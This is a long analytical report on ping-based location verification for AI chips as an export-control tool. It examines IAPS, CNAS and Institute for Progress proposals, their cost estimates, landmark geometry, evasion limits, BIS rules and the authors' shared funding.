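Busan, the main city in the south, is about 325 km from Seoul, so a round trip through straight fiber would take 3.25 ms. A chip in Busan could never pass the vacuum test from Seoul, and could pass the fiber test only if the signal met almost no detours or queues. A landmark in Busan would solve this, which is why Brass and Aarne want one in each major city near China. Ruling out North Korea would be harder because it begins 38 km from Seoul. At the fiber speed, the limit would be 0.38 ms, and generating the signature alone might take that long.

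Repeated measurement helps with some of these failures. Every genuine reply gives a valid distance bound, so the regulator can use the fastest one and ignore the rest. The Osaka times are averages, and the fastest replies from Tokyo would presumably have given a somewhat smaller circle. But repetition only removes temporary delays such as congestion, not the delay from an indirect cable route, which affects every reply.

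*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* proposes a different remedy. The landmark would send an ordinary ping to the chip's reported address, then a challenge that the chip has to sign. Congestion affects both, so subtracting the ping time from the challenge time should leave the signing time plus any extra travel time to the chip's real location. The method is useful for spotting anomalies, but it gives up the main strength of the distance bound because it depends on the ordinary ping being an accurate baseline. The post acknowledges that an owner could distort that ping.

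### What the $1 million pays for

The IAPS paper's summary gives the price as less than $1 million without a breakdown. Brass and Aarne give supporting figures only in a footnote, based on what they call extremely tentative calculations. They estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data center fees and maintenance.

Suppose "several dozen" means 36 and "several years" means three. Setting up the servers would then cost $54,000 to $108,000. Running them would cost $72,000 to $234,000 a year, or $216,000 to $702,000 over three years. The total is $270,000 to $810,000, which fits the claim. At the upper prices, running 45 servers for three years or 36 servers for four would bring the total to just over $1 million.

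So the figure covers only servers. It leaves out the work Nvidia or AMD would have to do to write the firmware, test it on every chip model and get customers to install it. It also leaves out the landmarks' own software, a chip registry, and the staff to run the system and investigate suspicious results. One engineer or investigator costing $200,000 a year would add $600,000 over three years, about as much as the servers.

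The size of the chipmaker's share is unclear. James Petrie, who proposed the off-switches scattered across a chip and once worked on firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update would not be that much work for Nvidia. His opinion is informed, but he supports the idea and gave no figure. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* applies the under-$1 million figure to the firmware update alone, although the footnote contains no firmware costs.

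The server budget has also grown, as both the number of servers and the price of each have risen several times over. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers near major data centers, at roughly $25,000 each per year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $7.5 million to $37.5 million over three years. The H100 demonstration used rented cloud servers, which Transformer suggests could bring the cost down again.

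Even the most expensive year of servers, at $12.5 million, would cost about a tenth of what the 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia were worth ($120 million). But that is nearly a quarter of BIS's entire enforcement budget in 2024. The original estimate is too low for a working program, but the check is probably still cheap for a government.

### Borders and private links

Brass and Aarne give Gdansk, about 100 km from Kaliningrad, as an example of a place where the check works poorly. If a chip registered in Gdansk were actually in Kaliningrad, a slightly slower reply would give a circle that covered both cities, and the delay would not look unusual. They consider this deception easy over such a short distance. It is much harder over a long one, because the delay needed to make both Canada and South Africa possible would be conspicuous.

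The landmark's position matters as much as the speed of the reply. Warsaw is about 280 km from both Gdansk and the city of Kaliningrad, and the exclave's southern border is closer to Warsaw than either city, so even a perfect measurement from there could not show which side of the border a chip was on. The landmark would have to be in Gdansk or beyond it, farther from the exclave. More landmarks in other parts of Poland would not help.

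Their second doubt is about private links. A company can lease a line that avoids the detours and queues of the public internet, so its chips reply sooner than a location algorithm predicts. Brass and Aarne found that researchers had mostly assumed, often without saying so, that nobody would do this, and that no one had calculated how far it could shift an estimate. They thought that determined adversaries could afford such a line, and many probably have one already.

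This is a serious weakness for the general problem, but it matters less for the anti-smuggling problem than the paper implies, because light in ordinary fiber is no faster when the cable is private. Even on the straightest possible line from Shanghai to Osaka, a message would take at least 6.8 ms. The formula would still place the chip at least 1,360 km away, so the chip could not pass as one in Tokyo.

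If too many honest chips fail, regulators will be tempted to loosen the rule by assuming a slower signal to allow for the internet's usual delays. If they assumed 100 km per millisecond, a message that arrived from Shanghai in 7 ms over a private line would give a bound of 700 km, and the chip would pass. Brass and Aarne mention calibrating the delays as a way to reduce failures among honest chips, but this can remove the protection that the strict formula provides. More landmarks would reduce failures without weakening that protection, but would cost more.

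### The spam filter

Brass and Aarne accept that a capable adversary will sometimes get around the check, but argue that it is still worth having. They compare it to an email spam filter, which stops many crude messages and which people use even though it misses some clever ones. Some smugglers would make mistakes. Owners who fear discovery would have to keep their deception consistent every time a landmark queried their chips, and even a state that did not mind being caught would have to spend money and effort on evading the check.

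The comparison holds better for small dealers than for large ones. Spam comes from many careless senders, but just two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in the diversion allegations that Epoch AI collected. A check that caught every careless trader but missed those two cases would have missed most of the chips. But a large smuggler has thousands of chips to account for, and a few wrong answers might be enough to start an investigation.

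The location check is much more useful if it rarely fails chips that haven't been smuggled. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 AI chips, smugglers have moved 2,400 to China, and all of those fail the check. If half of the remaining chips also fail, the regulator has 51,200 failures to investigate, and fewer than one in 20 is a smuggled chip. If only 1 percent of the remaining chips fail, there are about 3,400 failures, and seven in ten are smuggled chips.

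In practice, investigators would have a somewhat easier job than this, because chips in the same building share an internet connection and tend to fail the ping test together. One visit could clear thousands of them. But even a few dozen data centers with slow connections might be too many for BIS's only officer in Southeast Asia.

A chip registry would make the failures easier to sort, because a regulator with a record of where each chip should be could choose the landmark nearest to that place and look up who is responsible for the chip. A registry would also make cheating harder, as Brass and Aarne point out. An adversary would need large numbers of chips registered close to where it wanted to use them. Chips registered in Poland could serve someone in Kaliningrad, but chips registered in Canada would be of little help to someone in Shanghai.

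The design left open who should run the checks. Chipmakers or an agency such as BIS could do it, and either would need some oversight to prevent misuse. The design also left open the legal position in the countries where the chips are located.

### Shipping and storage

A landmark can time a chip only when the chip is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a later IAPS guide for policymakers, covers measures that could be in place within about a year. Avellar notes that timed checks offer little visibility while chips are being shipped or sitting in a warehouse before installation. The 2024 paper followed its two imaginary chips only from deployment onward.

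Smuggling typically happens in transit, along established trade routes that hide the chips' real destination, according to the investigations that Transformer summarizes. A chip that goes from a port in Malaysia straight to China may never send a landmark its first reply. The landmark would then have no normal reply time to use for comparison, and the chip's silence would look the same as that of a chip waiting for a data center to be finished. The check could still expose the diversion eventually, but only if the registry included a date by which the chip should have come online and someone followed up when it did not.

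Avellar therefore combines timing with video and in-person inspections, which, unlike timing, can be used on chips still in their boxes. In a video inspection, an auditor directs someone at the site to walk through it with a camera. This costs less than a visit, but the owner can stage the scene or fake the footage with AI. In-person inspections are more reliable but so labor-intensive that Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports. Timed checks would run in the background, and an anomaly would trigger a video call or a visit.

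This arrangement needs far more people than the landmarks do. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that even this would leave BIS short of resources. Exporters could do some of the work, and independent auditors could do more of it. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private auditing firms and that buyers of certain chips be required to hire one. No such accreditation exists yet, so for now the exporter or BIS would have to deal with a missing crate.

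## CNAS turns the design into policy, December 2024 and June 2025

IAPS had left open who should run the location checks and what a government should do with the results. Two CNAS working papers offered answers. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, published on December 11, 2024, proposed easier export terms for chips that can prove roughly where they are. Tim Fist, who had co-written CNAS's January report on secure chips, wrote it with Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, and Vivek Chilukuri, a former Senate staff member who directs CNAS's technology program. The second was the June 2025 paper in which Grunewald and Fist estimated the scale of smuggling. One of its six recommendations was a routine for checking chips after they ship.

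### What could start immediately

Most of the mechanisms in the December paper need more research, but CNAS described one, "country-level location verification," as "implementable immediately." Country-level verification means ruling out that a chip is in China, which is the narrower of the two problems IAPS had distinguished.

At the time, exporters needed a license to sell AI chips to Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and dozens of other countries, but BIS would normally grant it. CNAS suggested keeping that presumption of approval for chips with secure location verification and switching to a presumption of denial for chips without it. Chipmakers would then have a commercial reason to add the feature. The government would learn which countries and companies were losing chips to China, and could aim new restrictions at them instead of whole regions.

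The difficulty is the word "secure." The same paper acknowledges that the protections in Nvidia's chips would probably not stop an adversary who has the hardware, and it cites Nvidia's statement that sophisticated physical attacks on the H100 are out of scope. It also predicts that tamper resistance will matter a lot when officials decide which chips to exempt. A check that Nvidia could release immediately might therefore not qualify chips for the better export terms unless BIS accepted a lower standard at first.

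CNAS warned against rushing and did not strongly favor any design. It reports no test of its own, so its claim about immediate use relies on the IAPS paper and Nvidia's documentation. The claim is reasonable as a description of a first version that would catch ordinary smugglers.

### From Australia to Indonesia

An endnote illustrates the method with a server in Australia that checks chips sold to Indonesia, which lies between Australia and China. CNAS gives no city, distance or time limit, but a server in Darwin, on Australia's north coast, can serve as an example. The nearest part of Hainan is about 4,120 km from Darwin. (China also occupies closer reefs in the South China Sea, but they are unlikely sites for a data center.) At the fiber speed, a reply has to arrive within 2 × 4,120 ÷ 200 = 41.2 ms to rule Hainan out. Jakarta is about 2,720 km from Darwin, so a round trip over a perfectly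 straight fiber link would take 27.2 ms, which leaves 14 ms for detours, queues and the signature.

That leaves little room for indirect routes. The packet that IAPS traced from Moscow to New York travelled 47 percent farther than the direct distance. If its route were longer by the same proportion, a reply from Jakarta would take about 40 ms and pass with roughly 1 ms to spare. Using the speed of light in a vacuum lowers the limit to 27.5 ms, which a real connection between Jakarta and Darwin could not meet.

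The choice of city matters a great deal, as the same calculation for three other landmarks shows.

| Landmark | Distance to Jakarta | Distance to Hainan | Fastest fiber reply from Jakarta | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 2,720 km | 4,120 km | 27.2 ms | 41.2 ms | 27.5 ms |
| Perth | 3,010 km | 5,610 km | 30.1 ms | 56.1 ms | 37.4 ms |
| Singapore | 900 km | 1,970 km | 9.0 ms | 19.7 ms | 13.1 ms |
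| Jakarta | 0 km | 2,730 km | close to 0 ms | 27.3 ms | 18.2 ms |

Perth is a better landmark than Darwin for a chip in Jakarta, even though it is farther away. Jakarta lies almost on the direct line from Perth to Hainan, so a signal to Perth would travel about 2,600 km farther from Hainan than from Jakarta. The difference for Darwin is only 1,400 km. Even with a detour like the Moscow packet's, Perth would get a reply from a chip in Jakarta in about 44 ms, well inside the limit.

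Australia is a convenient place to keep a server safe from Chinese agents, but a server there can't comfortably cover all of Indonesia. Batam, an Indonesian island just across the strait from Singapore, is about 3,320 km from Darwin. A ping from Darwin to a chip on Batam would take at least 33 ms to return, and a detour of the usual size would make the chip fail the check. A landmark in Singapore could easily clear the same chip. The example shows that the geometry works, but a real network in the region would probably also need servers in Singapore or Jakarta.

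### Who keeps the time

The endnote also describes two ways of running the check. In one, the landmark sends the challenge and times the reply, as in the IAPS design, and the chip only has to sign. In the other, the chip contacts the landmark and times the answer itself. If the chip cannot prove that it is outside the restricted countries, it reduces its own performance. CNAS notes that this version would need much stronger security on the chip.

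When the landmark times the ping, the clock and the distance rule are on a server that the chip's owner cannot tamper with. The chip therefore has to protect only its signing key and the firmware that uses it.

The clock, the rule and the mechanism that slows the chip are all in the owner's building when the chip does the timing. If the clock ran at half speed, the chip would measure an 80 ms round trip from China as 40 ms, just inside Darwin's limit. The chip also has to verify that the answers come from a real landmark, so the landmark must sign them and nobody must be able to change the key that the chip uses to check the signatures. A weakness in any of these parts would be enough to defeat the check. The owner also has more reason to look for one, because a chip that failed the check would lose most of its value.

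The chip-timed version has the advantage of not depending on anyone to follow up. Under the server-timed version, a smuggler can unplug the network cable and keep using the chip, and the only consequence is a log entry. A chip that has to reach a landmark periodically would slow down by itself if it could not. But an honest customer's chip on a poor connection would slow down too, and IAPS's trials suggest that there could be many such chips. A failed check leads only to a question in a server-timed system, but in a chip-timed system it would slow a paying customer's data center, which few customers would accept.

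CNAS also mentions combining the location check with an offline license, which avoids part of this problem. The landmark would still do the timing, and a license that counts operations would not need a trustworthy clock on the chip. The chip would still have to enforce the license against its owner, so Nvidia could not safely introduce it through a quick software update.

### Nvidia's attestation interface

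For the signed reply, CNAS pointed to software that Nvidia had released in early access. The software lets an application query an H100 for evidence that nobody has compromised the chip. CNAS wrote that the core functionality for location checks "could already be available" in that software.

The "could" is appropriate because attestation includes neither a network of landmarks nor a guarantee of a quick response. Customers use it to check whether a chip is safe to use, so they have no reason to care about a few milliseconds. CNAS does not say how long an H100 takes to produce its report. In the Darwin example, anything over 14 ms would use up the whole time margin for Jakarta, even on a perfectly straight cable. A short, purpose-built signature might be much faster, but Nvidia would have to write new firmware instead of reusing the existing interface.

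Some supporters have since dropped the caution. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, states as fact that location verification uses "infrastructure already built into AI chips" and would need only a software update, which would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. The update may not introduce new ones, but Tee and Happel warn that an adversary could extract the keys from the existing hardware. Grunewald made a narrower claim, telling Transformer that modern GPUs have a feature for cryptographically attesting to their identity, which is accurate but covers one part of the system.

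### A first check within a month

Grunewald and Fist gave most of the work to the chip designer, in practice Nvidia, which they say has 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. Nvidia would release a firmware update, install landmarks in key locations outside China, and keep a list of its chips and their buyers. Ideally all chip designers would agree on one protocol and share the landmarks, but Nvidia could start alone.

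Buyers would have to verify their chips' location within a month of the shipping date and regularly afterward. Whenever a "notable batch" went missing, Nvidia would investigate and inform BIS. The first check would replace the inspections that exporters already carry out after some sales. BIS could enforce the system by making periodic proof of location a condition of export licenses for buyers outside the United States. Grunewald and Fist believe it could do this through the normal licensing process.

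The one-month deadline fills a gap in the IAPS design, which tracked chips only after deployment. It tells the exporter when to start asking about a chip that has never replied. But servers can spend more than a month in transit, in customs or in a warehouse waiting for a data center to get power. Nvidia would therefore need a way to grant extensions, which smugglers would also request.

For chips like the 2,400 H100s that stopped in Malaysia, the later checks matter more than the deadline. Grunewald and Fist do not say how often to run these checks or how many chips make a batch notable. With monthly checks, Nvidia would have learned of the chips' departure within about a month.

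By then the chips would have been in China, where BIS can do little to recover them, but BIS would have had information about the people who moved them. Setting up a shell company takes a few days and a few thousand dollars, according to Grunewald and Fist, whereas exposing one can take years. Exposing one in a month or two would be a large improvement. The smuggler can abandon the shell company, but the distributor that supplied it and the data center that housed the chips have businesses to protect. BIS could blacklist them, and Nvidia could stop selling to them.

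This also gives Nvidia a reason to hesitate. Criminal penalties apply only to willful violations, and a log showing that 2,400 chips had stopped responding to pings would make it much harder for the company to claim ignorance. Nvidia therefore seems less likely to adopt location checks voluntarily than to adopt them under a license condition or the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress the month before that would require them.

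### What the owner gives away

Grunewald and Fist present the check as voluntary. The owner decides whether and when to prove roughly where its chips are. The chip designer gets no access to other data, so models, training data and customers' work stay private.

The ping itself reveals little. A bound of 1,500 km around Singapore covers several countries, and one landmark is not enough to determine which of them the chip is in. But agreeing to be pinged is not really voluntary if the right to import chips depends on it, and refusing would be grounds for a report to BIS. The list of chips and buyers is more sensitive than any distance bound, since it would show how much computing power each customer owns. Nvidia probably already has much of this information about its direct customers, but less about those who buy through resellers.

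The paper also recommends that BIS keep its own database of large transfers. Anyone who initiated a transfer of more than 100 controlled items to a new owner or location, involving a foreign party or place, would have to notify BIS within a month. BIS could also ask an owner to verify a chip's location.

A notification would record a sale between two companies in the same server hall, which a ping cannot detect. A ping could in turn expose a false notification, such as one that listed chips in Shenzhen as still in Kuala Lumpur. Smaller transfers would not appear in the database, which is a limitation because, as Grunewald and Fist point out, smugglers can combine small orders into large clusters once the chips are in China.

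### How $1 million became the price

The only dollar figure for location checks in either CNAS paper came from IAPS. In a footnote, Brass and Aarne gave rough prices for a server and called the calculation "extremely tentative." On that basis, they wrote in the paper's opening summary that a software system would "likely" cost under $1 million to "set up and maintain for several years." The IAPS web page for the paper repeats that sentence without the footnote.

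Seven months later the figure appeared in the appendix to the December paper, where CNAS wrote that researchers had estimated that such a system "could be implemented with less than $1 million of investment." The endnote cites Brass and Aarne, but the paper omits the warning that the calculations were tentative. It also replaces "set up and maintain for several years" with "implemented," which sounds as though it includes the chipmaker's engineering, although the footnote had priced only servers. The later description of the $1 million as the cost of the firmware update departs even further from the footnote.

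"Researchers have estimated" also makes the two papers seem more separate than they were. Aarne and Fist had worked together on CNAS's January 2024 report. IAPS thanks Fist for input on the location paper, and CNAS thanks Aarne for feedback on the December one, so any of them could have restored the caveat.

Grunewald and Fist did not repeat the figure in June 2025. They described location checks as more cost-effective than inspections but gave no price. They also assigned the work to chip designers, to whom the error in the figure would matter far less than it would to BIS. Nvidia's net income was $30 billion in fiscal year 2024, and even IAPS's later and much higher estimate for servers, up to $37.5 million over three years, is about 0.125 percent of that.

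### Shared authors and funders

A small group of people wrote the CNAS, IAPS and RAND papers and commented on each other's drafts.

| Person | Organizations | Part in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Fist | CNAS, Institute for Progress | Co-wrote the CNAS papers of January 2024, December 2024 and June 2025; gave input on the IAPS design |
| Onni Aarne | IAPS | Co-wrote the CNAS paper of January 2024 and the IAPS design; gave feedback on the December paper |
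| Erich Grunewald | IAPS | Co-wrote the CNAS paper of June 2025; gave input on the IAPS design and feedback on the December paper |
| Tao Burga | Institute for Progress, formerly an IAPS fellow | Co-wrote the December paper as part of the IAPS fellowship |
| Gabriel Kulp | RAND | Led the RAND paper of January 2024; gave input on the IAPS design and feedback on the December paper |

IAPS lists the June 2025 CNAS paper among its own featured research. None of this is hidden, and it is common in a field with few specialists. The group also has some relevant experience, as Fist worked on AI chips and software for five years and Grunewald was a software engineer.

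Their funding overlaps too. DALHAP Investments Ltd paid for the December paper through RAND, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, supported the June one. Open Philanthropy has also funded all four organizations more broadly. Good Ventures, the foundation that publishes the grant records, lists $5.1 million for CNAS's work on AI policy in July 2022 (*Center for a New American Security*) and a further $8.3 million for the same purpose. For IAPS, it lists $3 million in January 2024 and $11.5 million in April 2025 (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*).

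Open Philanthropy's innovation policy program gave the Institute for Progress $9.3 million over three years. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president. Together these grants total about $48 million. Their stated purposes are broad, and none mentions location checks.

CNAS says that it keeps sole editorial control and takes no institutional positions. Its donors include individuals, corporations, foundations and governments. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organizations, so no chipmaker funds it. Nothing in the funding records suggests that a donor influenced any of the estimates. But a funder that worries about advanced AI may be more likely to support researchers who want closer oversight of AI chips, and those researchers may be more inclined to believe that such oversight is cheap.

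The overlap matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone with a map can check whether 41 ms is the right limit for Darwin, regardless of who paid for the paper. The number of landmarks, the price of the system and the ease of the firmware update are matters of judgment. CNAS adds very little evidence by repeating IAPS's conclusions about these, because many of the same people were involved both times.

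## The Institute for Progress: location checks as a condition of export

Tao Burga co-wrote CNAS's December 2024 proposal for easier export terms. In 2025, as a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, Burga alone wrote a chapter that developed the idea into draft regulations for the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a collection of policy proposals.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga argues that BIS should use its export rules to influence how chips are designed. BIS already bases its limits on technical characteristics, requiring a license only for chips above a certain performance. But a performance limit mainly encourages designers to make a chip slightly slower, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, and gives them no reason to make it harder to smuggle. Burga wants BIS to specify which security properties would earn a chip lighter restrictions, and to let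 the chip companies work out how to provide them.

### From 1,700 chips to 200

In January 2025, BIS (2025) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule, which restricted chip exports to all but 18 countries. An exception for smaller orders let a company in most of the restricted countries import about 1,700 H100s a year, worth some $42.5 million, without a license. The exception set no limit for a country as a whole, and Burga expected smugglers to use it by setting up shell companies.

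Burga proposed cutting the allowance to 200 chips a year, worth about $5 million, for buyers in less trusted countries. Those buyers could get the other 1,500 only if BIS had certified the chip model as "High Security."

To buy the 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia, a smuggler would have needed two shell companies under the original exception and twelve under Burga's cap. At a few thousand dollars each, the ten extra companies would add almost nothing to the cost of a $120 million purchase. They would take more work to run, though, and leave more records, because sellers had to send BIS each buyer's signed statement within 30 days of shipment. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 chips. Burga left that threshold unchanged, so an order just under the new cap would have gone out without advance notice.

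The lower cap covers countries on two BIS lists, one for national security and one for missile technology. Burga added India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand because modeling suggested that chips might be leaking through them, and left out Taiwan as a key strategic ally. The exception did not apply to China or Russia, and Burga argues that no security feature should earn them access, since a determined state might get around it. When BIS introduced its new license requirements in November 2026, it picked four of Burga's six additions, plus Brazil.

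### What a certified chip would have to do

Burga sets two security goals. "Effective oversight" means knowing whether a chip has moved to a restricted region, and whether it is being used by unauthorized people or for a prohibited purpose. Location verification and metering, for example, could reveal violations without exposing the user's data. "Rule enforcement" means making the chip less useful in the wrong place or for the wrong work. For example, fixed sets of chips and slower connections between chips could prevent unauthorized training of AI models, and offline licensing could enforce limits on who uses a chip and where.

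Delay-based location verification is the only mechanism that Burga names as quickly deployable, because advanced chips already have the functions it needs. Other mechanisms "may require years of R&D" before they are secure, but Burga doesn't say which ones or how many years. Ansari's later ratings agree with this distinction.

A ping covers only part of the first goal, because it can't identify the chip's user. This limit matters more since the November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 760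 H100s. A data center in Malaysia could pass every ping while a company in Beijing used all its chips. Metering might eventually help, but it is not ready.

### Sixty days and ten months

The appendix contains draft rule text with three requirements for certification:

1. From 60 days after publication, the exporter and BIS must be able to check easily and continuously, for example every month, that the chip has not moved to an ineligible destination. Burga's example is ping times to nearby secure servers.
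2. From 10 months after publication, the chip must become much less useful for certain prohibited activities, especially training dual-use AI models, and especially if it moves to an ineligible destination.
3. The features must resist tampering or make it evident, and be costly to circumvent, for example because the cost rises with every chip.

The proposal joins its first two requirements with "and/or." If that means "or," a chip with a location check and adequate protection qualifies permanently. If it means "and," the same chip would also need a way to throttle itself after ten months. The first reading fits the rest of the proposal better, since Burga expects some of the enforcement mechanisms to take years.

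Burga does not explain the choice of 60 days. They mark the earliest date on which BIS would accept a location check, not how long Nvidia would need to write the firmware and set up landmark servers. The third requirement could cause a longer wait, since CNAS had estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. BIS would have to accept weaker protection at first or leave the higher cap unused. Meanwhile, sellers would face the lower cap, for which the draft sets no later start date.

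Burga also asks for location checks that focus on avoiding false negatives, meaning chips that are in a restricted region but do not appear to be. This suggests a strict limit on reply time, perhaps based on the speed of light in a vacuum, and many honest owners' chips would fail it. Exporters would have to report regularly on whether certified chips still comply. The draft has no instructions for reporting a chip that is probably still in Jakarta but replies too slowly to prove it.

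BIS would certify each chip model once, and the decision would cover all identical chips. Burga prefers case-by-case judgment to a fixed technical standard because BIS cannot easily write specifications for technology that does not exist yet. He says, however, that a precise formula might suit location checks. Chip companies would have to prove that their chips qualify through adversarial testing, bug bounties or independent evaluators. The Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help BIS judge the results.

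Burga says all this needs no extra government spending. That seems optimistic, because someone has to assess the applications and follow up on chips that stop responding, and Burga also calls BIS chronically underfunded and understaffed. BIS's enforcement budget has since risen by $44 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), and its request for 2027 includes specialized engineers, though for enforcement cases and not for certifying chips.

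### The ping clause in the AI diffusion rule

The most recent precedent Burga cites is the AI diffusion rule. It created the status of "national validated end user" for companies that BIS approves in advance to receive large numbers of chips in one named country. The allowance started at the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per company and country in early 2025 and was due to reach about 320,000 in 2027. Burga writes that BIS required applicants for this status to be able to verify that chips had not left the country, and that it named delay-based verification as a possible method.

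The text of the rule is weaker than that. BIS required applicants to supply "an overview of the applicant's ability to verify" that the chips had not been moved from the authorized country, and gave ping times to nearby secure servers as an example. BIS could have rejected a company with a poor answer, but it set no minimum standard. The separate guidelines that approved companies had to follow required a full count of chips twice a year and did not mention pings.

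BIS also wanted proof that a chip was still in the right country, which a ping cannot easily show. Burga's draft, like the IAPS design, only requires proof that the chip is not in a forbidden country. Johor, the Malaysian state with many of the country's large data centers, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. For a data center 20 km from the border, even a landmark next door would need a reply within 0.2 ms, at the fiber speed, to show that the chip was still in Malaysia. To rule out China, the same landmark could accept a reply that took roughly a hundred times as long.

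The clause was never tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), although non-enforcement had suspended its requirements and license exceptions. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of the rule but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips. The question about ping times was presumably removed too. BIS officials took the idea seriously enough to mention it, but that isn't evidence that it works.

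Burga's older precedent did take effect. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard, and the large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard. The exemption is a good example of a security condition that changed what companies sell. But customers want encryption to work because it protects their data from outsiders, whereas a location check constrains the customer, and a smuggler will pay to defeat it.

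### No figures of its own

Burga's only figure for precision is "tens to hundreds of miles," given to reassure owners about their privacy. The chapter has no estimate of the number of landmarks or the cost of the system, and reports no trial. Its further reading consists of the CNAS paper from December 2024 and the IAPS design.

The institute's other publications do not include a technical study of chip location. Burga's staff page, IFP's *Tao Burga*, lists only reports on whether to sell particular Nvidia chips to China and recommendations for the government's AI Action Plan. Tim Fist leads an AI policy program at the institute, according to AIGI's *Tim Fist*, a profile from an Oxford research group, but CNAS published Fist's papers on location checks. The Institute for Progress therefore contributed a legal mechanism and relied on the earlier work for its claim that the technology is ready.

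### What a chipmaker would gain

Under Burga's scheme, Nvidia could sell each buyer in a less trusted country up to 1,500 more H100s a year without a license if the chips were certified. At $25,000 each, that is $37.5 million in additional sales per buyer, or $3.75 billion for a hundred buyers that used the whole allowance. Developing the firmware looks well worth the cost, even if it took a large team of engineers.

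The actual gain would have been smaller, because a buyer that wanted more than 200 uncertified chips could still have applied for an ordinary license. BIS would normally have granted one until the country reached its own limit, about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. Until then, certification would mostly have reduced paperwork and delay. After that, BIS would have refused further licenses, and certification would have allowed sales that were otherwise blocked. Nvidia's largest customers, which buy tens of thousands of chips at a time, would have needed a license or validated status whether or not the chips were certified.

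Certification also carries a risk for the chipmaker. An exporter that learned of successful tampering would have to tell BIS immediately, and BIS could then revoke the certification for the whole model. A company that kept testing its own chips might therefore lose sales. The testing that Burga proposes would help with the first application, but after that the company would have less reason to look for weaknesses.

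The incentive also depends on the restrictions staying in place. If BIS had adopted the scheme in early 2025 and Nvidia had started work at once, the reward would have disappeared in May, when BIS stopped enforcing the rule and companies in Malaysia and Singapore could again buy chips without a license. BIS loosened the restrictions further in January 2026 by opening a route for selling H200-class chips to China. Miller Chevalier describes the conditions as security, testing and production criteria, which mostly concern how the exporter and customer conduct the sale, and a chipmaker that had ignored location checks was no worse off.

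The November 2026 license requirements have restored some of the incentive. BIS exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States if certain reporting requirements are met. A version of Burga's proposal could extend the exemption to local companies that buy chips with a working location check. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

But such an exemption would be riskier than the original plan. Burga had argued that conditional controls could do little harm because they only added restrictions. If the check were easy to defeat, a certified chip would face the same 1,700-chip cap as before. Exempting chips that now need a license would loosen the controls, and a faulty check would let through chips that BIS might otherwise have stopped.

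BIS tightened its rules, relaxed them and tightened them again within 22 months, only slightly longer than CNAS's shortest estimate for developing secure hardware. A chipmaker might add a cheap firmware check in the hope of an exemption, but redesigning a chip for one would be a considerable gamble. The incentive is therefore weakest for mechanisms that need years of research, the ones Burga most wanted to encourage. Burga concedes that the government could reasonably just require location checks.

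## A seven-step implementation plan and the network studies behind it

Burga's draft rule would have let BIS accept ping checks after 60 days, but left chip companies to work out how to run them. The most detailed operating plan is a short document called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which builds on the IAPS design of the same title. The document has no byline, organization or date, but it must be later than its newest source, CNAS's paper of December 11, 2024. It cites Brass and Aarne as published research, which doesn't show whether IAPS produced it.

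Seven academics in security and networking gave interviews for the plan: Ari Juels of Cornell, Yuval Shavitt of Tel Aviv University, AbdelRahman Abdou of Carleton University, Katharina Kohls of Ruhr University Bochum, Yong Liu of New York University, and Nicolas Christin and Zachary Weinberg of Carnegie Mellon. The plan calls all seven professors, although *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) lists Weinberg as an independent researcher. Juels, Abdou, Kohls and Weinberg each co-wrote a study that the plan cites. A note at the top says that the seven did not write the plan and that readers should not take it as a statement of their views. The interviewees evidently know the subject, but the interviews don't mean that any of them checked the plan's numbers.

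### From rented servers to a flagged chip

The plan has seven steps:

1. The operator rents landmark servers from cloud companies, mainly in countries that import many AI chips and near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks ping one another. The operator knows where they all are, so the results show how delay relates to distance in each region.
3. The chip's owner opens the data center's firewall to the landmarks, because firewalls normally block pings from outside.
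4. The chip connects to a landmark and proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer issued.
5. That landmark passes the chip's address to others within range of its claimed location. Each of them pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
6. Each landmark converts its time into a maximum distance, and the operator combines these distances into a region where the chip could be.
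7. The operator repeats the check over hours or days and flags the chip only if the suspicious results persist.

Renting makes the first step cheap, but under the plan the operator should avoid data centers that use private backbone networks, which can add delay. The largest cloud companies carry much of their traffic on such networks, so the operator may have to rent from smaller ones. Under the plan, the landmarks should also connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, which means choosing sites country by country. The plan doesn't include the total number of landmarks or their cost.

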